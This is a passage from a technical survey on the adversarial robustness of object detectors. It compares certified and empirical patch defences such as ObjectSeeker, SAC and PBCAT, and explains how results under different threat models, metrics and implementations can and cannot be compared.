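Certified recall is the share of all true objects that pass this test. With YOLOv4 as the detector and a 32 × 32 patch, about 0.6% of the image, certified recall on PASCAL VOC was 24.6% for patches far from the object, 18.6% for patches near it and 7.5% for patches on it. On COCO the figures were 10.1%, 6.5% and 1.9%. AP50 on clean PASCAL VOC images fell by only half a point, but 4.0% of clean images triggered a false alert.

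Small objects account for much of the low recall. More than 15% of the objects in PASCAL VOC and 44% of those in COCO are smaller than the patch. Certified recall is much higher for large objects. For dogs in PASCAL VOC, it was about 60% when the patch was near them.

### Hiding half the image at a time

Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, dropped the classifier, whose errors had limited DetectorGuard, and used only an ordinary detector. Their method works like this:

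1. Divide the image with 30 evenly spaced vertical lines and 30 horizontal ones.
2. For each line, black out everything on one side, then everything on the other. This gives 120 masked images.
3. Run the detector on the original image and on all the masked ones.
4. Discard a box from a masked image if a box of the same class from the original image covers more than 60% of it.
5. Group the remaining boxes by overlap, merge each group into one box, and add the results to the boxes from the original image.

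If a line doesn't cross the patch, the whole patch is on one side of it, so one of the line's two masks removes the attack completely. The defender doesn't need to know the size, shape or position of the patch. Steps 4 and 5 are needed because the detector will find the same object in many masked images, and the duplicates would greatly reduce precision.

The certificate for an object again considers one patch position at a time. The tester keeps only the masks that cover the whole patch. On these images the detector's output is the same whatever the attacker prints on the patch, so the tester can compute it from the clean image. The tester then looks for a box m, with the right class, that satisfies

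$$\frac{\tau\,|m| - |m \setminus b|}{|b|} > T$$

Here b is the object's true box, bars denote area, and m∖b is the part of m outside b. The threshold τ is the 60% from step 4, and T is the share of the object that the final box must cover. The object is certified if such a box exists for every allowed patch position.

The condition is needed because the attacker still controls the detector's output on the original image and could create a box there that makes step 4 discard m. To do this, the box must cover more than τ|m| of m's area. At most |m∖b| of that area can lie outside the object, so the rest must lie on it. The box that replaces m therefore also covers part of the object.

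Suppose the object is 100 × 100 pixels and the masked image yields a box around the object's left half, with an area of 5,000 pixels. Any box that displaces it must cover more than 3,000 of those pixels, which is more than 30% of the object. If nothing displaces the box, merging it with others can only make it larger.

Xiang and colleagues compared both defences against a square patch covering 1% of the image. They used the same two detectors for each defence: YOLOR, a one-stage detector, and "Swin", which is Mask R-CNN with a transformer backbone. They set the confidence thresholds so that each system found 80% of the objects in clean PASCAL VOC images and 60% in clean COCO images. Certified recall therefore couldn't exceed these values.

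| Dataset and detector | Defence | Clean AP50 | Certified recall, far | Near | On the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, YOLOR | DetectorGuard | 93.0 | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| VOC, YOLOR | ObjectSeeker | 92.9 | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| VOC, Swin | DetectorGuard | 92.8 | 31.2% | 23.0% | 10.4% |
| VOC, Swin | ObjectSeeker | 92.6 | 68.0% | 55.2% | 22.5% |
| COCO, YOLOR | DetectorGuard | 69.6 | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
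| COCO, YOLOR | ObjectSeeker | 69.3 | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| COCO, Swin | DetectorGuard | 69.2 | 11.4% | 6.8% | 2.4% |
| COCO, Swin | ObjectSeeker | 68.9 | 34.9% | 24.8% | 11.7% |

ObjectSeeker does better in every case, even though its certificate, unlike DetectorGuard's, also covers the class label. Clean AP50 is only about one point lower than with the undefended detectors. The DetectorGuard figures differ from those originally reported partly because the two papers define "far" and "near" differently.

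An attacker who can put the patch anywhere will put it on the object, so the last column is the relevant one for most purposes. Masks do poorly there because they hide much of the object along with the patch. On a 500 × 375 image, a 1% patch is about 43 pixels wide and the vertical lines are 16 pixels apart. If the patch is in the middle of an object 100 pixels wide and a mask covers the patch from one side, the detector has to recognise the object from a strip at most 28 pixels wide, and possibly only 12.

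Enlarging the patch from 1% to 10% of the image hardly changes certified recall for patches near or far from the object, but lowers it for patches on the object. The patch's shape has little effect on certified recall. For YOLOR on PASCAL VOC, certified recall for patches on the object stayed between 16.8% and 21.3% as the patch's aspect ratio varied from 16:1 to 1:16.

A defender can protect against two patches by combining masks in pairs, but the number of masked images grows quickly. Xiang and colleagues tested this on 200 images with two patches of 0.5% each and reported certified recall of 51.7% for patches far from the object, 24.6% for patches near it and 5.1% for patches on it. They checked only a small sample of the possible pairs of positions, so these figures are estimates, not strict guarantees.

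ObjectSeeker's 120 extra detector runs require a lot of computation. DetectorGuard uses roughly twice as much computation as an ordinary detector, and it certifies more objects than ObjectSeeker when the computing budget is below about 20 times that of an ordinary detector. With eight graphics cards and other optimisations, ObjectSeeker can process a PASCAL VOC image in 40 milliseconds.

### What counts as detecting the object?

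All the certified recalls in the table use T = 0, so ObjectSeeker passes if its final box covers any part of the object. A box around a pedestrian's foot would count, although its IoU with the true box would be far below the usual 0.5. Raising T greatly reduces certified recall for patches on the object, but recall for far and near patches stays stable until T is large.

Even a high T wouldn't rule out boxes that are much too big. The guarantee depends only on how much of the object the box covers, so an attacker who produced one "person" box around the entire image would satisfy it for every person in the scene. A car might still brake for such a box, but it couldn't use the box to steer around the people.

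Xiang and colleagues also built a version that guarantees an IoU of 0.5. Its certified recall is about 50% on PASCAL VOC and 40% on COCO, but only for patches far from the object.

DetectorGuard offers a weaker guarantee. It counts an alert as a successful defense, so an attacker who only wants to stop a robot may just need to trigger alerts. A detected box can also prevent an alert even if its label is wrong. Xiang and Mittal argue that a car that mistakes another car for a pedestrian will still stop, which is reasonable for obstacles but not for traffic signs.

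Neither certificate covers attacks that add objects. ObjectSeeker keeps every box from the original image, including any that the patch creates.

A patch covering 1% of the image is also fairly small. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that works without access to gradients. It starts with a small patch and enlarges it only when progress stalls. The median patch covered 8.3% of the image for both YOLOv5 and YOLOS, a transformer detector. The attack suppressed the most confident class in 77.5% of the images for YOLOv5 and 59.1% for YOLOS.

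DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker were still the only certified defences in a large 2025 comparison of patch defences for detectors. Newer work has tested certificates mainly on classifiers. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) compares certificates with the results of real patch attacks and finds a much smaller gap between them on ImageNet than on a simpler dataset of traffic signs. A similar comparison for ObjectSeeker would show how much its certified recall understates its real robustness.

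*MRCert* (2026) addresses how to certify images that already contain a patch, once a system is in use. ObjectSeeker can't do this because its certification needs the clean image and the true boxes.

### Finding the patch and blacking it out

A defender can try to find the patch and cover only that area, instead of trying many masks. *Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) does this with a small segmentation network that labels each pixel as patch or background. The defence, called SAC, blacks out the patch and passes the rest of the image to an unmodified detector.

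An attacker can design a patch that fools the segmentation network as well, so Liu and colleagues trained the network against such patches. They first trained it on 55,000 images with patches computed against the detector. Then they ran PGD against the segmentation network to find patches it would fail to mark, and trained it on those. This training needs no object labels because the trainer knows where each patch is.

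The network may still miss part of the patch, and the remaining pixels could be enough for an attack. SAC therefore fills in the shape. If the patch is a square of known size s × s, it works as follows:

1. Compare the network's mask with every possible s × s square in the image.
2. Count the pixels where they disagree, including missed patch pixels and marked background pixels.
3. Black out every square for which this count is at most γs², where γ is a chosen tolerance.

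For example, the network might find 8,500 of the 10,000 pixels in a 100 × 100 patch and wrongly mark 300 others. Its output then differs from the true square by 1,800 pixels, so a tolerance of 0.2 is enough to cover the whole patch. If the size is unknown, SAC tries several sizes and raises the tolerance gradually until it finds a match.

Liu and colleagues prove that the shape-completion step of SAC (Segment and Complete) covers the entire patch whenever the segmentation network's error is within a set tolerance. They do not prove that the error stays within that tolerance under attack, so SAC is an empirical defence.

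Segment and Complete (SAC) uses a segmentation network to find patches, then removes them from the image. On 1,000 COCO images, a 100 × 100 pixel patch lowered Faster R-CNN's AP50 from 49.0 to 14.4 without a defence, but only to 45.0 with SAC. When the attack targeted the segmentation network and the detector together, AP50 with SAC was still 44.0. With JPEG compression as the defence, AP50 fell from 37.2 to 18.0 when the attacker took the compression into account. Training against patches designed to fool the segmentation network contributed most to SAC's result under adaptive attack, raising AP50 from 18.7 to 40.5. Filling in the shape of the detected patch added another 3.5 points.

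Later tests of SAC were less favourable. *PBCAT*, by Li and colleagues, tested it against an adaptive version of AdvPatch, an attack that uses a printed patch to hide people from detectors. SAC raised AP50 from 37.3 to 57.1, still far below the 96.2 on clean images. Against clothing covered in an adversarial pattern, AP50 with SAC was below 1. SAC can't complete such a pattern into a square, and blacking out all the clothing would also remove most of the person.

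### Training on patches and faint noise together

Adversarial training doesn't require locating the patch, but early attempts with detectors achieved little. Liu and colleagues took a Faster R-CNN trained on clean images and adversarially trained it on patches for ten epochs. AP50 under a 100 × 100 patch rose only from 14.4 to 18.6, while clean AP50 fell by almost nine points.

Computation is one obstacle to training detectors against patches. Earlier patch training for classifiers searched for the most damaging position in each image and then ran PGD there. A detector's image may contain many objects, each of which needs its own patch. With seven objects, ten candidate positions and ten PGD steps, one model update would take 7 × (10 + 10) = 140 passes through the network. *IPG* (2025) concludes that there are too many possible placements to make generating a new patch at every training step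 practical.

PBCAT avoids the search by reading the weak spots from the gradient. For each batch of images, it goes through these steps:

1. For about half of the objects, choose a random square near the centre of the box. Its side is 0.28 times the box's diagonal, or 40 pixels for a 100 × 100 object.
2. Divide the square into 64 smaller ones and keep the half where the loss has the largest gradients.
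3. Let the patch change the pixels in these small squares by up to 64/255.
4. Add noise of up to 4/255 to every pixel in the image.
5. Use a single backward pass to update the detector, the patch and the noise.

The perturbation is

$$\delta = \text{Apply}(\delta_p \odot M,\, x) + \delta_g$$

where δ_p is the patch, the mask M selects the small squares, and δ_g is the noise over the whole image. "Apply" pastes the patch onto the image x. The position is random because the detector could otherwise learn to work out the object's box from the location of the patch.

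PBCAT reuses each backward pass in this way, which is called free adversarial training, and starts from a robust backbone. Training Faster R-CNN took 44 hours, ten hours more than the same recipe with only L∞ noise.

Li and colleagues tested the result on people, using attacks that were absent from training. AdvTexture and AdvCaT are patterns for whole outfits, which they rendered on a 3D figure. The attacks on the defences were adaptive. These are some of the AP50 results for Faster R-CNN:

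| Defence | Clean photographs | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| SAC | 96.2 | 57.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Jedi | 92.3 | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| NAPGuard | 96.1 | 47.0 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| MTD | 92.3 | 54.6 | 1.4 | 34.5 |
| Robust backbone, L∞ training | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Jedi removes areas with unusually high entropy, meaning dense, random-looking detail, and NAPGuard is a network trained to detect patches. Neither helps much against adversarial clothing. Adversarial training with L∞ noise does help, even though the noise is far fainter than any printed pattern. The paper's claim that this training outperformed every defence without adversarial training is true only for clothing, since SAC and Jedi both scored higher against AdvPatch.

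The noise is essential. Training on square patches alone gave a score of 35.4 under AdvPatch, slightly below the score with no defence, and less than 2 under both clothing attacks. Adding the noise raised these scores to 72.8, 24.9 and 19.5. Selecting small squares by gradient helped most against the clothing attacks, raising the scores to about 60 and 56. Selecting them at random gave only 14.2 under AdvTexture.

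Training with larger patches made the detector less robust, even to patterns that cover a whole outfit. Doubling the width of the training patch lowered AP50 from 78.3 to 63.4 under AdvPatch and from 50.8 to 24.6 under AdvTexture. Li and colleagues suspect that large, strong patches destroy too much of the object for the detector to learn from.

The improvement is less consistent for other detectors. PBCAT raised FCOS's score under AdvPatch by only four points, to 58.0, but raised its score under AdvTexture from 0.0 to 55.1. DN-DETR scored 56.3 under AdvPatch and 56.8 under AdvCaT, but only 16.8 under AdvTexture.

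PBCAT's advantage also shrinks when the task covers all 80 COCO classes. Under a 200-step PGD attack that puts a small patch on every object, Faster R-CNN scored 37.8 with PBCAT, 30.7 with L∞ training and 18.4 without a defence. For FCOS and DN-DETR, PBCAT beat L∞ training by only about one point.

Li and colleagues computed AdvPatch patches on each of their three PBCAT detectors and tested them on the other two. Every detector did worst against the patches computed on itself, which suggests that the white-box tests were sound, since this is the expected result if the attack uses the detector's gradients properly. Li and colleagues also ran the PBCAT detector on videos of people wearing real adversarial clothing, and it found the people in most frames.

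### A common test for eleven defences

Papers on patch defences use different patches, sizes and positions, so their results are hard to compare. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 defences under the same conditions. The researchers used 13 attacks and 11 detectors to produce 94 patches, then pasted these onto photographs from COCO and the Inria pedestrian dataset to make 94,000 images.

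The main test measures how well a defence restores person detection. The attackers had full access to the detectors but did not account for the defences. Without a defence, the average AP50 was 30.7. The table gives each defence's average AP50 and its lowest AP50 for any detector. The last column summarises a separate test with adaptive attacks.

| Defence | Approach | Average AP50 | Lowest AP50 | Under adaptive attacks |
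|---|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | Generative model | 76.5 | 55.8 | Less robust than DIFFender |
| PAD | Segmentation of patches | 76.1 | 41.0 | Held up |
| NAPGuard | Detection of patches | 75.9 | 46.9 | Weakened |
| LGS | Smoothing of sharp detail | 71.6 | 29.6 | Weakened |
| Ad-YOLO | Detection of patches | 63.1 | 26.6 | Weakened |
| SAC | Segmentation of patches | 60.9 | 20.6 | Easily bypassed |
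| Jedi | Removal of high-entropy areas | 58.9 | 19.0 | Held up |
| Zmask | Removal of areas with excessive activation | 56.7 | 6.4 | Held up |
| DIFFender | Diffusion model | 56.2 | 12.0 | Held up fairly well |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences. The defences that held up better rely on complex or random models, or on properties that nearly all effective patches share. Except for PAD, these are the three defences with the lowest averages in the main test.

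The explanation is most convincing for Jedi and Zmask. A patch that evades them by avoiding high entropy or excessive activation also loses much of its effect on the detector. The PBCAT tests support this for Jedi, which scored best under the adaptive AdvPatch attack among the defences without adversarial training.

PAD and DIFFender may have done well because they were tested against weak attacks. Zheng and colleagues say that PAD's use of SAM, a large segmentation model, makes it difficult to optimise an adaptive attack with gradients, and that the randomness of DIFFender's diffusion model has a similar effect. But this may be gradient masking, which leaves the detector's weaknesses in place. An attacker could average the gradient over many random runs, or use a method that doesn't need gradients.

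PAD is also slow, taking about 30 seconds per image, compared with 71 milliseconds for NutNet and 44 for SAC. When Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patches, several other defences overtook PAD because it tended to mistake people for patches and remove them.

NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet left attackers with the lowest success rate despite locating patches only moderately well. Patch-detection accuracy, the main measure in some earlier papers, therefore doesn't reliably show which defence best restores detections.

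In the benchmark's test with one patch from the T-SEA attack and YOLOv3 as the detector, the certified defences ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard scored 69.2 and 68.5 AP50, while the empirical defences NutNet and PAD scored 87.4 and 86.6. But these patches appear to have targeted only the undefended detector. An adaptive attacker could lower the empirical scores much further, whereas no patch within the threat model can hide an object that ObjectSeeker has certified.

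### Patches unlike those in training

Some attackers use generative models to make patches that look like ordinary pictures, such as a dog or a cartoon. Most defences in the benchmark did little against them. SAC improved AP50 by 12 points under T-SEA but did not improve it under GNAP, a natural-looking patch. NutNet improved it by 31 points under T-SEA but only 7 under GNAP. However, the natural-looking patches were much weaker attacks. Undefended detectors still scored 73.5 under GNAP, so the defences had less to recover.

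Zheng and colleagues found that natural-looking patches differ from the other type in their overall statistical distribution, but differ little in sharp detail. This counts against the usual explanation that natural-looking patches lack the sharp detail defences use to detect patches. They suspect instead that defences fail because the defences' training data contain too few natural-looking patches.

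When Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard on their own more varied patches, AP50 rose by 15.1 points on average. The average includes two attacks that were absent from the new training data, but the gains on those two were very uneven. Under AdvCloak, SAC's AP50 rose from 4.2 to 71.3, while Ad-YOLO's rose only from 18.3 to 22.4. Zheng and colleagues don't report adaptive attacks on the retrained defences, so the improvement may not hold against an attacker who knows about them.

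*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) likewise identifies unfamiliar patches and noise as a weakness of current defences. Attackers can deliberately create unfamiliar patches by computing new ones against an already hardened detector. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* repeatedly trains YOLOv10 on the latest patches and then attacks it again. Patches from later rounds did more damage than those from the first. Detectors from later rounds were also more robust, but against patches from a still later round, they recovered only part of the performance they had on clean images.

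## How can results under different threat models be compared?

One detector scores 32 AP50 under attack at an L∞ budget of 8/255, and another has a certified AP50 of 4 at an L2 budget of 0.36. These results aren't enough to tell which detector is more robust, because they cover different sets of perturbations, and the attack gives an upper bound on worst-case AP50 while the certificate gives a lower bound. For a comparison to be valid, one set of allowed perturbations must contain the other, or the two tests must match in nearly every detail. Few published results meet either condition, and papers define ε in different ways.

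### Upper bounds, lower bounds and containment

Let W(S) be a detector's worst-case AP, the lowest AP an attacker can cause by choosing one perturbation from the set S for each test image. Nobody can compute it exactly for a realistic detector. A certified AP, C(S), can't be higher than W(S), and the AP under an actual attack, A(S), can't be lower. A larger set T gives the attacker more choices, so worst-case AP can only stay the same or fall. Together,

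$$C(T) \le W(T) \le W(S) \le A(S) \qquad \text{whenever } S \subseteq T$$

When one perturbation set contains another, a certificate for the larger set also holds for the smaller one, and an attack within the smaller set gives an upper bound on worst-case AP in the larger one. For example, if PGD at 4/255 lowers a detector's AP50 to 25, its worst-case AP50 at 8/255 is at most 25. Its worst-case AP50 at 2/255 could still be anywhere between zero and the clean AP50.

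Every perturbation set includes the unchanged image, so clean AP is also an upper bound on worst-case AP, though a weak one. For the smoothed YOLOv3 of Chiang and colleagues, worst-case AP50 at an L2 budget of 0.36 lies between the certified lower bound of 4.2 and the clean AP50 of 32.0.

Proving that one defence is more robust than another requires showing that its certified AP exceeds the other's AP under attack for the same set of allowed perturbations. Researchers usually compare the two detectors' APs under attack instead. Both are upper bounds on worst-case AP, so the ranking is reliable only if the attack came about equally close to the worst case for each detector. RobustDet's lead over MTD disappeared when Li and colleagues reduced the attack's step size, because the original attack had been far from RobustDet's worst case.

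Comparing two certificates shows which detector has the stronger guarantee, but not which is more robust. ObjectSeeker certifies more objects than DetectorGuard, but some of the difference could come from a tighter proof.

### Published budgets rarely contain one another

Chiang and colleagues don't state YOLOv3's input size. At 416 × 416, a common setting, a colour image has d = 519,168 values, and √d is about 721. The largest L∞ ball that fits inside the L2 ball of radius 0.36 then has a radius of 0.36/721, or about 0.13/255. But an L2 attacker with a budget of 0.36 can change a single value by 0.36, or about 92/255, which exceeds an L∞ budget of 8/255. An L∞ attacker with a budget of 8/255 can reach an L2 norm of 22.6, about 63 times the L2 budget. Neither attacker's ball contains the other's, and the same is true for any colour image larger than about 6 × 6 pixels.

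The certified AP50 of 4.2 therefore gives no guarantee against L∞ perturbations of 8/255. A detector that withstood every L∞ perturbation up to 8/255 would be guaranteed to withstand L2 perturbations only up to 0.031, less than a tenth of the smoothing budget.

Patches don't fit into either ball, since even a patch covering 1% of a 300 × 300 image can have an L2 norm of 52. Robustness to patches also doesn't guarantee robustness to noise over the whole image.

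Some perturbation sets contain others, such as balls of different sizes in the same norm at the same resolution. A brightness change of up to 0.1 also lies inside the L∞ ball of radius 0.1, because it shifts every pixel value by the same amount, which is at most 0.1. A proof for that ball would cover the brightness change, but the brightness proofs for runway detectors cover only a line through the ball.

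### Which published results belong together?

Results within each row of the next table are directly comparable. The PGD attacks maximise the class loss, and results are AP50 unless the table gives another measure.

| Allowed change | Dataset and input size | Test | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 8/255 | VOC, 300 × 300 | 20-step PGD on SSD | No defence 1.3; plain adversarial training 20.7; MTD 19.6; CWAT 21.0; RobustDet 0.7; robust backbone 25.2 |
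| L∞, 8/255 | VOC, 1000 × 600 | 20-step PGD on Faster R-CNN | No defence 0.1; plain adversarial training 19.0; robust backbone 32.2 |
| L∞, 4/255 | COCO, shorter side 800 | 20-step PGD, robust ConvNeXt-T backbone | Faster R-CNN 32.4; FCOS 31.7; DN-DETR 32.0 |
| L2, 3 | VOC, 300 × 300 | 40-step PGD | SSD 1.8; SLipSSD 7.4; LipSSD 16.6 |
| L2, 5 | VOC, 300 × 300 | 40-step PGD | SSD 0.8; SLipSSD 2.7; SSD with MTD 16.8; SLipSSD with MTD 13.2 |
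| L2, 1 | KITTI, 1024 × 1024 | 40-step PGD | SSD 22.9; SLipSSD 53.8; LipSSD 65.3 |
| L∞, 50/255 | VOC, size not stated | EBAD on YOLOv3, probably computed before the defence | Trained on clean images 28.1; trained on 75% OSFD and 25% EBAD 64.8 |
| L2, 0.36 | COCO, size not stated | Certificate from median smoothing | YOLOv3 4.2; Faster R-CNN 1.5 |
| Brightness, ±0.1 | LARD, 128 × 128 | Formal proof | SSD 40 of 50 images; YOLOv3-tiny 50 of 50 |
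| Patch on the object, 1% of the image | VOC, size varies | Certificate, Mask R-CNN | DetectorGuard 10.4% recall; ObjectSeeker 22.5% recall |
| AdvPatch | Photographs of people | Adaptive attack on Faster R-CNN | No defence 37.3; SAC 57.1; PBCAT 77.6 |

Comparisons between rows are mostly invalid. Faster R-CNN scores 32.2 on PASCAL VOC and 32.4 on COCO, but the dataset, budget, resolution and backbone all differ, so the similarity is a coincidence. With a robust backbone on PASCAL VOC at 8/255, SSD scores 25.2 and Faster R-CNN scores 32.2. This suggests that Faster R-CNN is more robust as a complete system, but not that the defence works better on it, because the resolution changed along with the detector.

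Results under different budgets can still be compared if the detector with the higher score was attacked with the larger budget. For example, SSD with MTD scored about 16.8 AP50 under an L2 budget of 5, while LipSSD scored 16.6 under a budget of 3. If the attack on SSD with MTD came close to the worst case, that detector's worst-case AP50 at a budget of 3 is about 16.8 or higher. LipSSD's is at most 16.6, so SSD with MTD is probably at least as robust.

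Matching budgets by how much they damage a detector works only if the detector keeps a reasonable share of its AP under attack. Undefended SSD's AP falls to 1.3 at L∞ 8/255 and to 1.8 at L2 3, but these similar scores don't establish that the two attacks are equally hard to resist, because both are near zero. Raising the L2 budget from 3 to 5 lowers SSD's AP by only one point, while it lowers SLipSSD's by 4.7.

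The most useful missing experiment would be to run the L2 attacks from *LipSSD* on the robust SSD from Li and colleagues. This would show how much of the robustness learned under L∞ carries over to L2. Another team could do it with little effort because Li and colleagues released their code and trained detectors. Both papers use 300 × 300 inputs for SSD and the same PASCAL VOC test set.

### The same ε can mean different limits

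Winter and colleagues measured the perturbations that several attacks produced on PASCAL VOC images. The next table gives the averages, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 255. The last column is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), the distance between a trained network's internal features for the original and perturbed images. Lower values mean the images look more alike.

| Attack | Stated ε | Measured L∞ | Measured L2 | LPIPS |
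|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD | 10 | 10.0 | 4,224 | 0.11 |
| EBAD | 30 | 30.0 | 12,339 | 0.40 |
| EBAD | 50 | 50.0 | 20,282 | 0.62 |
| CAA | 10 | 43.5 | 4,797 | 0.13 |
| CAA | 30 | 56.1 | 9,464 | 0.31 |
| OSFD, computed on Faster R-CNN | 5 | 7.0 | 7,708 | 0.17 |
| OSFD, computed on YOLOv3 | 5 | 7.0 | 8,256 | 0.20 |
| Phantom Sponges | 70 | 90.0 | 9,746 | 0.23 |

In EBAD, ε is a strict limit on the final perturbation, while in CAA it limits each step, so the total perturbation can be much larger than ε. The perturbation in OSFD exceeds its nominal value of 5, and the value of 70 in Phantom Sponges controls the L2 norm, not L∞.

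At ε = 10, CAA's largest changes are more than four times as big as EBAD's, so equal ε values don't imply equal budgets. The two attacks have similar L2 sizes, so CAA must make its large changes to relatively few values. Tripling CAA's ε raises its measured L∞ by only 29%.

### Which norm best matches what people see?

Winter and colleagues found that L2 follows LPIPS more closely than L∞ does. In their measurements, ranking the eight settings by L2 gives the same order as LPIPS, except that Phantom Sponges and CAA at ε = 30 swap places. Ranking by L∞ matches LPIPS much less well, with Phantom Sponges as the largest perturbation even though three other settings have a higher LPIPS.

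Winter and colleagues' main example against L∞ is weaker than it looks. OSFD has the lowest L∞ in the benchmark, but its LPIPS is nearly twice that of EBAD at ε = 10. However, they measured OSFD's L∞ at the resolution where the attack computes the image, and its L2 and LPIPS after resizing the image back. A typical PASCAL VOC image of 500 × 375 pixels has 562,500 values, so if none changed by more than 7, the L2 norm could be at most 7 × √562,500 = 5,250, yet the measured norms are 7,708 and 8,256. The resizing probably altered fine detail, so part of the contrast comes from measuring two versions of the picture. Even without OSFD, L∞ disagrees with LPIPS on six of the 15 pairs of settings, while L2 disagrees on only one.

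All these attacks spread their changes over the whole image, so L2 may be a poorer guide for concentrated ones such as patches.

Winter and colleagues judged perturbations hardly visible below an LPIPS of about 0.2 and saw artefacts above 0.3, but they didn't test these thresholds with viewers. LPIPS also varies between images. For CAA at ε = 30, the average is 0.31 and the standard deviation is 0.13, so the same setting can be nearly invisible in one picture and obvious in another. LPIPS is useful for comparing attacks after they have been generated, but no defence in the results table uses an LPIPS limit for adversarial training or for certifying robustness.

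### Missed objects, wrong labels and false boxes

Two detectors can have the same AP50 under attack and fail in different ways. Winter and colleagues therefore add two metrics. AP_loc is AP with all classes merged into one, so a well-placed box around a dog counts as correct even if its label is "cat". The classification success ratio (CSR) is the share of true objects that the detector both finds and labels correctly:

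$$\text{CSR} = \frac{\sum_{c} TP_c}{N_{GT}}$$

For each ground-truth object, the tester takes the highest-confidence predicted box with an IoU above 0.5 and checks its label. TP_c is the number of correctly labeled boxes in class c, and N_GT is the number of ground-truth objects.

Suppose a detector finds and labels all ten objects in an image. If an attack changes four labels, CSR falls to 0.6 and AP_loc stays the same. If the attack hides four objects instead, CSR again falls to 0.6, but AP_loc also drops, so readers need both metrics to tell these attacks apart. Because a missed object still counts in the denominator, CSR isn't quite independent of localisation failures, although Winter and colleagues describe it that way.

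On undefended YOLOv3, the mislabelling attack EBAD lowered CSR by 51.0% and AP_loc by 19.5%. OSFD lowered AP_loc from 79.6 to 5.2 but left CSR at 25.6, meaning the detector still found and correctly labelled about a quarter of the objects. If those detections had ranked above every false box, AP_loc would have been at least about 26, so confident false boxes, which CSR ignores, must explain part of the drop.

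Attack success rates are even harder to compare because papers define success differently. Winter and colleagues note that EBAD counts an image as a success if the target object gets the chosen wrong label at an IoU above 0.3. ASC, an attack that hides objects, requires an IoU above 0.5 for a correct detection and uses a different confidence threshold for each detector. ShiftAttack counts an object as a success if it has lost every correct box but still has a misplaced box with the right label.

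*ARMOR* (2026), a defence against patches that hide cars in aerial images, uses the detector's average confidence on the true objects as its main metric. It reports AP only for the main results and ablations. Average confidence directly measures whether a patch suppresses a car, but it ignores false detections, so a defence could raise the score by increasing the confidence of every box, including those on empty ground.

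Comparisons are even harder when the models produce different kinds of output. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness in the Edge VLM Era* (2026) tests patches on both detectors and vision-language models, which may return only one box for a described object. It requires an IoU of 0.5 from both, applies a confidence threshold of 0.5 to the standard detectors, and counts malformed output as a missed detection. The last rule makes sense for a system that needs a usable box, but a model that often formats its answers badly would look vulnerable even without an attack. Its failure rate on clean images is needed to separate formatting errors from the effect of the patch.

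### The same name can hide a different detector

TOG is much more effective against the YOLOv3 in its own code than against the one in MMDetection, a widely used detection library. Winter and colleagues found that the attack reduced AP50 from 78.7 to 1.9 on TOG's version, but only from 75.8 to 59.5 on MMDetection's. TOG's vanishing attack showed a similar gap, leaving an AP50 of 17.2 on TOG's version and 66.9 on MMDetection's.

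Computing attacked images on one undefended copy of YOLOv3 and testing them on another is a transfer attack, even though both detectors have the same name. A team that tested a new defence this way could report an AP50 near 60 without making the detector any more robust. The best adversarially trained Faster R-CNN reaches only 32.2 under a proper white-box attack.

Resizing can have a similar effect. AFOG, a recent attack on transformer detectors, concentrates its changes on vulnerable parts of the image. Winter and colleagues ran it against DETR with an L∞ limit of 30 on the 0–255 scale. AP50 was 13.2 on the attacked images at the size the attack used, but 66.6 after the team resized the images to their original dimensions. Interpolation blends neighbouring pixels, which probably weakens the attack's finely tuned pattern.

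The relevant score depends on the threat model. An attacker who can write directly to the detector's input bypasses resizing, so 13.2 applies. An uploaded file goes through whatever resizing the system performs, but an adaptive attacker would compute the gradient through that step, so 66.6 may greatly overstate robustness even for uploads.

### Is DINO robust, or just hard to reach by transfer?

DINO is a transformer detector descended from DETR, unrelated to the self-supervised backbone of the same name. In the benchmark by Winter and colleagues, it uses the large transformer backbone Swin-L and has a clean AP50 of 89.6. The CAA and EBAD attacks, computed on other detectors, lowered its AP50 by less than 5%, while OSFD, computed on YOLOv3, lowered it by 27.3%.

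Winter and colleagues conclude that modern attacks fail to transfer to transformer detectors, but their evidence for unusual resistance comes from one detector, DINO. OSFD computed on YOLOv3 lowered AP50 by 89.5% on the original DETR, which has a transformer head, and by 85.5% on Mask R-CNN with Swin-T, a transformer backbone. Their table also includes a stronger attack on DINO than the one they cite in the text. OSFD computed on Mask R-CNN with Swin-T, a smaller backbone from the same family as DINO's, lowered DINO's AP50 by 40.2%, to about 54.

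White-box attacks give a very different result. *Corrupting Attention* attacks DINO with Swin-L on COCO at an L∞ budget of 8/255, using ten PGD steps of 2/255. The attack targets the detector's attention weights rather than the detection loss. These weights determine how much each part of the image contributes to the features of another part. The attacker records them for the detected objects, defines a corrupted pattern, and searches for a perturbation that pushes the weights towards that pattern.

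The most damaging attention pattern against DINO reverses the original ranking, so that each part of an object attends most to what it previously attended to least. This lowered average precision on COCO from 56.8 to 1.4. Random noise with the same budget lowered it only to 56.2, and AFOG, the strongest earlier attack, lowered it to 7.3.

The same paper allows a cleaner comparison between transferred and white-box attacks, because the detector, dataset and metric stay fixed. It quotes results for five attacks computed on other models with a budget of about 16/255, which left DINO with a COCO average of 42.3 to 50.7. The white-box attack reduced that average to 1.4 with half the budget. DINO therefore scored well under the transferred attacks because those perturbations suited it poorly, and its scores are not evidence that it can withstand an L∞ attack.

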